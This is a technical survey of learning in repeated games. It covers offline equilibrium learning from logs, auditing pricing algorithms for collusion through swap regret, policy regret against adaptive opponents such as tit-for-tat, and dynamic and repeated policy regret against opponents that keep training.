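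Learning only from the actions taken can have economic consequences. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a running estimate of each action's value and, in its basic form, updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Hartline reports simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which sellers set prices with a simple version of Q-learning. Prices were competitive when the sellers saw what every price would have earned, but settled above the competitive level when they saw only the profit from their own price, although nobody had programmed them to collude.

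### Logs made by other players

A learner can fill gaps in its log by exploring only if it can still play. Cui and Du (2022) asked what a fixed log must contain for a learner to find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

In a fixed environment, a cautious learner acting alone can find the best course of action if the log covers it, by assuming the worst about everything the log lacks. This coverage isn't enough in a game. In the example below, the row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one, and the log contains any amount of data on three of the four combinations.

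| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | not in the log | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is Top and Left if the missing payoff is 0, and Bottom and Right if it is 1. The log is the same in both cases, so the learner can't use it to tell which game it is in, even though the log covers the equilibrium in both cases. The best compromise is for both players to mix evenly between their two actions, but in either game they could still gain 0.25 between them by best-responding. More data on the other three combinations never reduces this gain.

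To check that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, the learner has to know what each player would get by deviating alone. The log must therefore cover every combination in which at least one player uses its equilibrium strategy, a condition Cui and Du call unilateral concentration. They prove that no weaker condition on coverage suffices, and that when it holds, a cautious learner's error shrinks like 1/√n with the number of logged games n. The learner needs more games when the required deviations are rarer in the log. In concurrent work, Zhong and colleagues found a similar condition for games with too many situations to list individually.

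If the equilibrium uses one action per player in a two-player game with ten actions each, the condition requires 19 of the 100 combinations. Logs of expert play are unlikely to contain them all. If two players have already found the equilibrium and stick to it, their log contains only one combination, however long they play. Logs of clumsy or experimental play can be far more useful because they may include more of the required combinations.

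A learner that knows the payoffs doesn't have this problem in a one-shot game, since it can compute what every deviation would earn. But it still has to rely on moves the logged players made against someone else, and no log records how they would have reacted to the learner.

### Measuring regret from a log

An outsider can also use the log to check how well a player did. Suppose the payoffs are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the outsider draws n rounds uniformly at random from the whole game. For each action, the outsider computes how much more the player would have earned on average in the sampled rounds by always playing that action. The largest of these averages is the estimated regret.

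Each round's difference lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, all N estimates are within e of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$n\ge\frac{2}{e^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

For ten actions, an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, that is about 4,800 rounds, however long the game was. A thousand actions would require about 8,500, but an error of 0.01 with ten actions would require 120,000. The first 4,800 rounds of the game can't be used instead, nor can any other selection related to how play went.

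Regret computed from a log describes one run of play, not the rule behind it. A log of fictitious play against a biased coin would show low regret, even though fictitious play is not Hannan consistent. A Hannan consistent rule can also have high regret in a finite log, because the definition allows any finite number of bad rounds.

### When the payoffs are private

An outsider often doesn't know what the players want. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid for space next to search results. The auction data show how many clicks each bid would have won and at what cost, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually infer that value by assuming that everybody's bids are in equilibrium, but Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser's regret is low.

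Suppose an advertiser gets 10 clicks a day for $5. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for $9, and a lower one 6 clicks for $3. If the advertiser has no regret, the four extra clicks are worth at most the extra $4, and the four clicks lost by bidding lower are worth at least the $2 saved, so a click is worth between $0.50 and $1. If we allow regret of up to $0.40 a day, the range widens to between $0.40 and $1.10. Each alternative bid adds one such inequality, and together they define the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the data. Sometimes no value fits with zero regret, and the smallest regret that fits is then a lower bound on the advertiser's true regret.

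Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine Bing accounts that changed their bids frequently, up to several times an hour, and so probably used algorithms. For about 30 percent of the listings in an account, some value per click fitted the bids with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The researchers suggest that the algorithms were still learning on those listings. That is plausible, but the method assumes that a click's value stays constant all week, so an advertiser whose value changed would also appear to have regret.

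Low regret still seems to be a useful assumption. Hartline cites later work in which methods based on it predicted behaviour better than classical methods did, in experiments with people and in advertising auctions when the supply changed.

### Auditing for collusion

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the sellers. Reading the source code may not help, since it is hard to tell from a neural network's code how it will behave. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller's log instead. For each round, the log lists the posted price, the resulting demand, and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. A seller passes if its estimated swap regret is low for at least one plausible production cost.

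They use swap regret because sellers may legitimately know things the regulator doesn't. A hotel can charge more on busy weekdays without colluding. Its prices show that it can tell the days apart, and low swap regret means that it responded well to whatever it knew. External regret would be too weak a test even without such private knowledge. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller leads a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers have vanishing external regret, yet they earn more than in any correlated equilibrium.

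The audit needs far more data than the calculation with known payoffs, because the log shows demand only at the posted price. The required number of rounds is of order

$$\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\Big)^2\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where k is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, α the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price, and δ the chance of error. Such a test passes sellers whose regret is at most $\bar r$ and fails those above $2\bar r$. For ten prices up to 1, each posted at least 1 percent of the time, with $\bar r$ = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives two billion, before an unstated constant factor. It is an upper bound, so fewer rounds may be enough.

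Collusion may also leave only a little regret. In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. If both sellers collude, the first seller's best deviation is to cut its price to about 0.52, which raises its profit by only 0.006 per round, or less than 4 percent. An audit with a tolerance of 0.05 would not detect this collusion.

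The 2024 version of the audit requires sellers to post every possible price now and then, which many would rather not do. The 2025 version lets them leave prices out but assumes that each missing price would have earned as much as it possibly could. Suppose a seller with a cost of 1 always charges 5 and sells in 40 percent of rounds, for an average profit of 1.6 per round. If the seller has never tried 4, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought at that price, for a profit of 3, and so assigns the seller a regret of at least 1.4. The seller can safely skip 5.10, because demand there can't be higher than at 5, so that price would have added at most 0.04 to the average profit.

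Neither version can measure a seller's true costs. In the example with two sellers, the first seller's collusive price of 0.60 is the best response for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so the seller would pass if the regulator considered that cost plausible. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers whose prices had settled above the competitive level. The audit detected high regret when it allowed only a narrow range of costs around the true one, but not when the range extended far above it. The researchers conclude that a regulator may first have to investigate which costs are reasonable in that market.

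## What does low regret leave out when others react?

External regret compares the learner's payoff with what each other action would have earned against the opponents' logged moves. But the opponents made those moves in response to the learner's actual play. An adaptive opponent might have responded differently to another action, so the comparison may describe a history that could not have happened.

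Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that when an opponent reacts to the learner, the regret benchmark is what the learner would earn by secretly playing other actions while the opponent reacted to the original ones. No learner could do this, so it is unclear why anyone should want to match those earnings.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how much payoff can be at stake. Each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the other player's.

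| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Learner defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.4 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 0.2 more if the other player defects. So each round in which the learner cooperates adds at least 0.2 to its regret for not always defecting. The share of rounds in which a Hannan consistent learner cooperates must therefore approach zero, whoever the opponent is. Sampled fictitious play starts defecting almost immediately, because defecting is the best response to any sample that contains at least one round. If both players are Hannan consistent, each player's average payoff per round approaches 0.2.

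A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 each per round, three times as much. But each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because always defecting would have earned 1 per round if the other player had still cooperated every time.

Here are 100 rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent.

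| Learner | Earns | Best fixed action against the moves actually made | Best fixed action if the opponent reacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | 20.8 | 20.8 (defect) | 60 (cooperate) |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 60 | 100 (defect) | 60 (cooperate) |

Judged by external regret, the learner who earns 20.8 has played perfectly and the one who earns 60 has played badly. The defecting learner can't detect its mistake from its record. The record shows that the opponent defected 99 times, and defecting is the right reply to that, but it doesn't show that the learner's own defections caused the opponent's.

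### Policy regret

The last column of the table is the benchmark for policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined and named. Write $b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ for the opponent's move in round t after the learner has played $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$. Then

$$P_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(a,b_t(a,\dots,a)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(a_t,b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big),$$

with expectations taken if anybody randomizes. External regret has $b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ in both sums. The two are equal if the opponent is oblivious. Against tit-for-tat, the learner who always defects has policy regret of 39.2 after 100 rounds, and the one who plays tit-for-tat has none.

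A learner can achieve low external regret by harming itself. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one action provokes the opponent into a move against which every action earns nothing. A learner that keeps choosing this action has no external regret, because the alternatives would also have earned nothing against the same moves.

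Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents no learner can keep both low. In a simple case of the paper's construction, the learner can wait or grab, and the opponent trusts it only if it waited in both of the last two rounds. If the opponent trusts the learner, waiting earns 1/2 and grabbing earns 1. Otherwise both actions earn nothing.

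A learner that always waits averages 1/2, the highest average possible here, so its policy regret is zero. But grabbing would have earned 1 in every round against an opponent who stayed trusting, so its external regret is 1/2 per round. To get rid of that regret, the learner has to grab nearly every time the opponent trusts it. It earns nothing in the two rounds after each grab, so it averages at most 1/3, and its policy regret is at least 1/6 per round.

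### How the idea developed

In 2002, Neri Merhav and three colleagues studied learners whose payoff in a round depends on their current action and their last few. According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, Merhav's group found a rule with policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ but did not explain what was wrong with the usual measure of regret.

A year later, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo made the objection explicit, with tit-for-tat as their example. They proposed a learner that tries out whole strategies, which they call experts. The nth time it picks an expert, it follows that expert for n rounds. It records only what the expert earned while being followed, not what the expert would have earned in other rounds. Usually it picks the expert with the best record, and it explores at random less and less often.

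Against tit-for-tat, a learner that tries defecting for one round can earn 1, which makes defecting look good. If it defects for ten rounds, it averages at most 0.28, because the opponent retaliates from the second round on. If it cooperates for ten rounds, it averages at least 0.54, even if the opponent starts out retaliating for an earlier defection. A learner that uses ten-round trials can therefore discover that cooperating earns more, without knowing anything about tit-for-tat.

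Arora, Dekel and Tewari turned the idea of longer trials into a general recipe for opponents with bounded memory, whose moves depend only on the learner's last m actions. The learner divides play into blocks of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and passes the block's average payoff to an ordinary low-regret rule for bandit feedback as if the block were a single round. If that rule's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, policy regret is at most

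$$\tau R\Big(\frac{T}{\tau}\Big)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. With the right block length, the total is again of order $T^{2/3}$. For two actions, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one action, blocks of 75 rounds give a bound of about 0.04 per round, while the same rule without blocks has external regret of at most 0.003. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent, so a learner using these blocks would average at least 0.56 against it.

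For the block method, bounded memory has to mean that the opponent remembers only the learner's recent actions. Limiting how many rounds the opponent looks back is not enough because, as Liu and colleagues point out, players can store information in their own actions. For example, a player who defects whenever either player defected in the previous round looks back only one round, but a single defection by the learner makes this player defect forever, because it keeps responding to its own last move.

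More recent work by Liu and colleagues compares the learner with strategies that may react to past play. By that measure, two players using tit-for-tat have total regret of at most 0.4, however long they play. The best deviation is to defect in the final round, since an earlier defection gains 0.4 but then loses at least 0.6 when the learner returns to cooperating. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, reduces policy regret to about order √T when opponents have bounded memory and their reactions vary smoothly with the learner's strategy.

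### Opponents who never forgive

Without some such assumption, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the learner's first move, so that every later action earns 0 if that move was Left and 1 if it was Right. A learner that opens with Left with probability p has an expected policy regret of about pT over T rounds, because always playing Right would have earned 1 per round. The opponent can instead punish whichever first move is more likely. With two actions, that move has probability at least 1/2, so the opponent can force an expected policy regret of at least about T/2.

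Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this argument to prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. A better learning rule does not help, because the learner makes the harmful choice before it has anything to learn from. External regret stays at zero because, after the first round, the learner's current action never affects its payoff.

Players who want to cooperate can cause the same problem as this strange opponent. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which the learner chooses Left or Right and earns 2 if its partner matches it. One kind of partner plays Left as long as the learner has always done so. Another does the same with Right. If the learner ever departs from what the partner expects, the partner switches permanently to a safe third move that gives the learner 1.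 A learner that doesn't know which kind it faces can pick a side at random and stick to it, which averages 1.5 against either kind. No rule can guarantee more, although the right fixed action would earn 2. As Loftin and Oliehoek say, an agent could plausibly retreat to something safe when its partner starts off unexpectedly.

The loss can be nearly total. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent in a game like the matching game who flips coins for the first s rounds. If the learner's first s picks match a secret string, the opponent lets the learner win every later round. Otherwise the opponent keeps flipping coins. For s = 20, a learner picking at random has about one chance in a million of finding the string, and the opponent's play reveals nothing about it.

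These problems can begin when an opponent reacts only slightly. *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) finds that no regret is impossible to achieve if even one player is slightly responsive. The regret in this result is amended to take the opponents' reactions into account. Liu and colleagues cite the paper as showing that vanishing external regret is impossible when players respond to each other. That can't be right as it stands, since sampled fictitious play and many other rules achieve vanishing external regret against every adaptive opponent.

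### Partners who forgive

Perhaps the problem arises only with opponents who permanently punish the learner's early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek rule them out by assuming an "open-ended" partner. With this kind of partner, every mistake is reversible, because a learner that commits to one action forever will get the same long-run average payoff as if it had played that action from the start.

The longer trials of de Farias and Megiddo also need a partner whose reaction to an action becomes clear within a time that doesn't depend on past play. Fictitious play violates that condition. If the learner has played Left for 1,000 rounds in a game where both players want to match, a partner using fictitious play will not switch to Right until the learner has played Right for about 1,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds of Left, the wait is about 100,000 rounds. A partner using sampled fictitious play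 would be about as slow. Fictitious play is still open-ended in games where both players have the same payoffs, because the partner always eventually adapts.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that open-endedness is not enough. In their game, each player picks one of N actions, with N at least 3, and the learner earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the payoffs. For any learning rule, there is an open-ended partner against which the learner's long-run average falls short of the best fixed action's by at least about

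$$\frac12\Big(\frac{N-2}{N}\Big)^2.$$

That is 0.06 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and close to 1/2 for very many.

The proof uses a different partner for each kind of learner. If a learner eventually settles on one action, its partner picks at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then rewards only an action the learner was unlikely to settle on. With ten actions, such a learner earns at most about 0.2 on average, although one of the actions would have earned 1 in the long run.

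Other learners never stop switching. The partner knows the learning rule, so it can work out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action. The partner picks at random for longer than that and would start matching the learner's action only afterwards. The learner nearly always switches too soon, averages 0.1 with ten actions, and never finds out that staying with any one of them long enough would have earned it 1. The formula gives a lower figure than either case alone because it also covers learners that choose at random whether to settle.

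Each of these partners is built to defeat one particular learning rule, so the theorem does not mean that learners must fail with the partners they are likely to meet. If a learner is not guaranteed to settle, the partner's strategy may not even be computable. It is still unknown whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs about the learner.

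### The case for external regret

A guarantee of low policy regret always depends on an assumption about the opponents. A log can't confirm that assumption, because the assumption concerns play that never took place. A guarantee of low external regret needs no such assumption, and an outsider who knows the payoffs can estimate external regret from a log.

Low external regret also ensures a minimum payoff. Let v be the highest average payoff that a mixed strategy can guarantee whatever the opponents do. Against the moves the opponents actually made, that strategy would have averaged at least v, and the best single action would have done at least as well. So a Hannan consistent learner averages at least v in the long run, even against opponents who react, punish past moves or change their rules. This minimum is 1/2 in the matching game and 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Mannor and Shimkin (2007),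 in *Regret Minimization in Repeated Matrix Games with Variable Stage Duration*, note that repeated play lets a learner exceed the minimum when an opponent departs from its worst-case strategy.

Low policy regret does not guarantee this floor. Suppose the opponent in the matching game always picks the opposite of the learner's last pick. Any fixed action would earn at most one point in the whole game, so a learner can have almost no policy regret while earning almost nothing. The learner with blocks of 75 rounds, for example, can score only in the first round of each block, so it averages at most 1/75 of a point per round, far below the floor.

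The two approaches can be combined. De Farias and Megiddo note that their learner also reaches the floor if one of the experts it tries is a low-regret rule. The learner can then fall back on that rule against a hostile opponent and still learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

The choice between the two measures matters less when the learner has little influence on its opponents, as may be the case for one small bidder among thousands. If no fixed action would have changed the opponents' moves in more than 1 percent of rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the two benchmarks, and therefore the two regrets, differ by at most 0.01 per round.

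Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that external regret and policy regret also nearly agree when two learners both use stable, low-regret rules, so both learners have low policy regret as well. A rule is stable if changing the last m moves it has seen hardly changes what it does next. For exponential weights, the resulting changes in play add up to at most order m√T over T rounds, so the average change per round vanishes as T grows. Sampled fictitious play is stable in the matching game because changing a few rounds shifts the lead by much less than the noise from sampling.

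However, their benchmark replaces only the learner's last m moves before each round. A longer commitment can have a much larger effect. In the stag hunt described earlier, where a shared stag gives each hunter 4 and a hare gives 3, two low-regret learners can keep hunting hare without regret. Switching to stag for ten rounds would gain either of them almost nothing. But if one had hunted stag from the start, the other would eventually have switched to stag too, since hunting hare beside a stag hunter yields 1 less per round than joining the stag hunt. The first hunter would have averaged close to 4, so its policy regret over the whole game is close to 1 per round.

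## What can be guaranteed against agents that keep training?

An opponent that keeps training can change its play without any prompting from the learner. Suppose that in 10,000 rounds of the matching game, the opponent plays Left for the first 5,000 rounds and Right for the rest. Sampled fictitious play matches Left almost from the start. When the opponent switches, the record contains 5,000 Lefts and no Rights, and a random half of it contains more Lefts than Rights until the two counts are nearly equal, close to the end of the game. The learner therefore keeps playing Left and wins only about 40 of the last 5,000 rounds.

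The learner's external regret is nevertheless slightly negative, because it earns about 5,040, while always playing Left or always playing Right would have earned 5,000. A player who switched along with the opponent would have earned 10,000.

Low external regret is more useful in some other games, even when the opponent switches. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the rounds and paper for the second. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, equilibrium play, which mixes the three actions evenly, averages zero. Always playing paper would have won the first half and tied the second, so a Hannan consistent learner averages at least about half a point per round. Switching from paper to scissors at the halfway point would have earned a full point per round.

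### Benchmarks that change

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a whole sequence of actions $c_1,\dots,c_T$ instead of one fixed action:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(c_t,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

No learner can keep this low against every sequence. If the opponent in the matching game flips a fair coin each round, some sequence matches it in all T rounds, while every learner matches it in only half of them on average. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit how much the benchmark may change. Tracking regret allows the benchmark to switch actions at most S times. If the benchmark uses mixed strategies, one can instead limit its variation, which is the sum of the largest changes in any action's probability from each round to the next. External regret is the special case with no variation.

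Restarting, which helped learners with short memories, also gives a bound on tracking regret. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner restarts exponential weights every M rounds. In a block where the benchmark keeps one action, the learner loses at most $2\sqrt{M\ln N}$ to it. At most S blocks contain a change, and each of those costs at most M. The total is at most

$$\frac{2T\sqrt{\ln N}}{\sqrt M}+SM,$$

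which comes to $3(S\,T^2\ln N)^{1/3}$ for the best choice of M. Here are the results for two actions and a million rounds.

| Changes in the benchmark | Best block length | Bound per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,850 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 411 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.57 |

The per-round bound vanishes if the number of changes grows more slowly than T. With a change every 100 rounds, it is useless in the matching game, where a learner who flips coins loses only 0.5 per round to any benchmark. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook describes a better rule, fixed share, which moves a little of the total weight to each action after every round so that no action's weight becomes too small to recover. Its tracking regret is of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors.

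The opponent can change its play a lot without requiring a different benchmark. For example, if the opponent's probability of playing Left drifts between 0.6 and 0.9, Left remains the best response throughout. A problem arises only when the best response changes often and the learner would gain much by following those changes.

Li and Tewari name tracking regret as a goal for sampling that favours recent rounds, but they leave the problem open. A simple example, with figures that are not from the literature, shows the difficulty. In it, the learner keeps the latest round with probability 1/2, and each earlier round with 99 percent of the probability for the round after it. When the opponent switches sides for good, the new side becomes the more common one in the sample after about 69 rounds, instead of thousands. But the sample contains only about 50 rounds on average, however long the game,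 so the learner has the same lasting regret as with a fixed-size sample. Against an opponent who plays Left 60 percent of the time, that regret is 0.016 per round. To be Hannan consistent, the learner would have to forget more and more slowly as play goes on, and it would then take longer and longer to notice a switch.

### Games that change

Payoffs can change too. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, Left gives the learner 1 and Right gives 0 in the first half of a game, and that these payoffs are swapped in the second half. The learner could get 1 in every round, but each fixed action averages only 1/2, so a learner with no external regret may get half of what was available. In a zero-sum game with changing payoffs, low external regret guarantees the value of the game with averaged payoffs, which can be well below the average of the individual rounds' values.

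Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, therefore add up the differences between the player's payoff and the value of each round's game, and call the total dynamic Nash equilibrium regret. They also measure external regret and an extension of the duality gap, which is the two players' combined gain from best-responding. Their algorithm has guarantees for all three measures at once. It uses one learner to combine a group of others, and doesn't have to be tuned in advance to how much the payoffs change. The guarantees adapt to the amount of change, and match the best known results when the payoffs are fixed.

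### Repeated policy regret

Dynamic regret still holds the opponents' moves fixed, so it misses their reactions, just as external regret does. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that allows for both change and reaction, which they call repeated policy regret. Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's strategy in round t, which gives a probability for each action after every possible history, and let $\sigma_t$ be the opponents' strategies in that round. Let $J_T$ be the learner's expected total payoff over T rounds. In terms of payoffs (Liu and colleagues use losses), the regret is

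$$\max_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in C_T}J_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\sigma_{1:T})-J_T(\pi_{1:T},\sigma_{1:T}),$$

where $C_T$ is the set of permitted benchmarks. The opponents' strategies are the same in both terms, but their moves can differ, because a different benchmark produces a different history for them to respond to. The benchmark can itself react to the history, as tit-for-tat does, and can change over time. The policy regret of the previous section compared the learner only with a fixed action.

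Low repeated policy regret is impossible without limits on the benchmark. The benchmark's total variation must grow more slowly than T, for the same reason as with dynamic regret. The benchmark must also have imperfect recall, meaning it can't respond in arbitrarily different ways to every different history. A strategy with perfect recall can tell which round it is from the length of the history, so it could follow any sequence of actions while formally never changing.

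Opponents must have imperfect recall too, or they can punish whichever first move the learner is more likely to make, as in the previous section. Liu and colleagues show that an opponent can do this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma even if it never looks back more than one round. The opponent's first move is a signal that determines which of the learner's first moves it will punish. In the second round it defects if the learner made that move and cooperates otherwise, and from then on it repeats its own previous move.

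If the learner gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, its regret is at least 0.5 per round.

### Memory that fades

To rule out such opponents, Liu and colleagues require memory to fade exponentially. Take two histories that end in the same L rounds but differ before that. For some γ below 1, the probabilities p and p′ that a player gives an action after these two histories must satisfy

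$$1-\gamma^{L+1}\le\frac{p}{p'}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}.$$

When γ = 1/2 and two histories share their last five rounds, differences in earlier rounds can change a probability by at most 1.6 percent of its size. A player can still remember events from long ago, but they hardly affect its play.

The condition also limits reactions to recent events. When L is zero, it compares two histories with nothing in common, and the ratio still can't fall below 1 − γ. Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and 0 after defection, so it violates the condition for every γ below 1, even though it is the measure's motivating example. In a two-player game, two of the three learning methods below need γ to be at most 1/8. An opponent with two actions can then vary its chance of cooperating by less than 7 percentage points, for example from 47 to 53 percent, whatever the learner has done,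 and most opponents worth cooperating with react more strongly than that.

### Three ways to learn

All three methods of Liu and colleagues require the learner to know the opponents' strategies after each round, not only their moves. This includes the probabilities they would have used after histories that never occurred. A learner could compute these probabilities from copies of the opponents' current models, but not from a log of play.

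One method is a perturbed leader with restarts. The learner divides play into blocks and chooses the strategy with the best record in the current block after adding random noise. Finding that strategy is a hard optimization problem because the payoff in a round depends on the product of many earlier probabilities, and the method assumes the learner has a program that can solve it. Opponents may change arbitrarily fast, provided their memories fade. If the benchmark's variation is at most $P_T$, average regret falls like $(P_T/T)^{1/5}$, plus an error from cutting off old history that shrinks as the learner looks further back.

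A second method avoids the hard problem by minimizing a simpler quantity, local repeated policy regret. For each round, this measures what the learner would have gained by changing its strategy in that round alone, with everybody reacting afterwards, and it adds up these gains. The total is linear in the benchmark's strategies, so the learner can improve its own in small steps by gradient descent. It may miss gains that require a lasting change of behaviour. The bound on the average has the form

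$$|A|^{m+1}\sqrt{P_T/T}+\big((2n+1)\gamma\big)^{m+1},$$

apart from constants and smaller factors, where n is the number of players, m is the number of past rounds that the learner takes into account, and |A| is the number of combinations of actions. With two players, two actions each and γ = 1/8, the second term falls below 0.01 at m = 9. The factor in front of the square root is then about a million, and getting the first term down to 0.01 takes roughly $10^{16}$ rounds for each unit of variation.

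Liu and colleagues tested this method in a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, and two hare hunters earn 0.5 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter earns 0.8 and the stag hunter 0.1. In a single round, hunting stag earns more on average only if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time. They ran the game 10,000 times from random starting strategies, for 100,000 rounds each, with memories of one, two and three rounds. They report that minimizing local regret led the players to the stag outcome more often. Since both players used the method, the experiment gives little evidence about how it performs against opponents that train in other ways.

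The third method minimizes repeated policy regret itself, but it works only if opponents change their strategies slowly. It treats the last M rounds as the state of the game and chooses how often each combination of recent history and next moves should occur. The average payoff is linear in these frequencies, which removes the hard optimization. But the frequencies also depend on the opponents' current strategies, which the learner discovers only after choosing. The learner must use their earlier strategies instead, so its errors stay small only if the current ones are close to those.

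For an average regret of at most ε, this method needs T to be at least of order

$$\frac{\Delta_T}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the total variation of the opponents and the benchmark, and the order hides factors that depend on the game and the length of memory. Fading memory takes a milder form here. Players may look back only M rounds and must give every action some minimum probability. Tit-for-tat qualifies if it makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time.

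If every player achieves low repeated policy regret over a long stretch, and the players then cycle through those strategies forever, the result is close to a subgame perfect equilibrium. No player could gain much by deviating after any history, at least with deviations of limited variation. Liu and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can minimize repeated policy regret without further assumptions, because computing equilibria of repeated games is hard with three or more players.

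### What retraining does to these conditions

The following calculation, which is not from the literature, illustrates how fast a retrained model changes in this sense. Suppose the opponent is a model that its developer updates every 100 rounds, and each update moves the probability of some action by 0.3. Over T rounds, the variation is 0.003T. The requirement that T be at least $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$ then becomes $\varepsilon^4\ge0.003$, so ε can't go below about 0.23, however long play continues. If instead the updates get smaller, with the nth update moving the probability by $0.3/\sqrt n$, the variation is only about $0.06\sqrt T$.

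| Size of the nth update | Variation after a million rounds | Rounds needed for ε = 0.1, ignoring hidden factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.3/√n | 60 | 360,000 |

For ε = 0.01, the shrinking updates would need about $4\times10^{13}$ rounds, so even an opponent that meets the slow-change condition can take far too long to learn about in practice.

Variation counts the largest change in behaviour after any history, including histories that rarely occur. An update that changes a model's behaviour by 0.3 in one rare situation counts as much as one that changes it by 0.3 in every situation. Measured variation would therefore tend to exceed the change seen in ordinary play.

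Some learning rules automatically change slowly. In the matching game, after n rounds, one more round shifts the choice probabilities of sampled fictitious play by at most about $0.4/\sqrt n$, so its variation over T rounds is at most about $0.8\sqrt T$. Ordinary fictitious play can switch sides every round, so its variation can be as large as T. Sampling thus protects the player who uses it and makes that player easier for others to learn about.

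A further complication, and I think the most serious, is deciding whether training is part of the opponent's strategy. Suppose $\sigma_t$ is the model in use in round t. The benchmark then faces the same sequence of models as the learner did, which leaves out the learner's influence on training, since different play would have produced different training data and hence different models. If each model also ignores the history between updates, the opponents' moves under this definition don't depend on what the learner does, and repeated policy regret is the same as dynamic regret.

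To include that influence, one can treat the whole training process as a single strategy that responds to the full history. The benchmark is then tested against the models that its own play would have produced, but the training process must now have a fading memory. Exponential weights and sampled fictitious play don't have one, since they give old rounds as much weight as new ones. Liu and colleagues note that some regularized learning rules do. These rules pull the strategy back towards a fixed reference at every update, so the effect of old rounds shrinks geometrically. But a small γ requires a strong pull, which would also leave the opponent little room to learn.

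### Games with several steps

In many interactions between agents, early moves affect what is possible later. A Markov game models this with states. In each step, the players' moves determine their payoffs and the next state, and an episode ends after H steps. A policy is Markov if each move depends only on the current state and step. External regret now compares the learner with the best fixed policy against the policies the opponent used in K episodes.

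In a repeated one-step game, a learner can achieve low external regret against any opponent, even if it sees only its own payoffs. This is no longer true when the game has several steps. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees the states and its payoffs but not the opponent's moves. In the paper's example, the opponent turns the game into a combination lock. A secret string of H bits determines the right action in each state, and the learner gets the high payoff only if it acts correctly at every step. The opponent randomizes the path through the states in each episode, so the states reveal nothing about the string.

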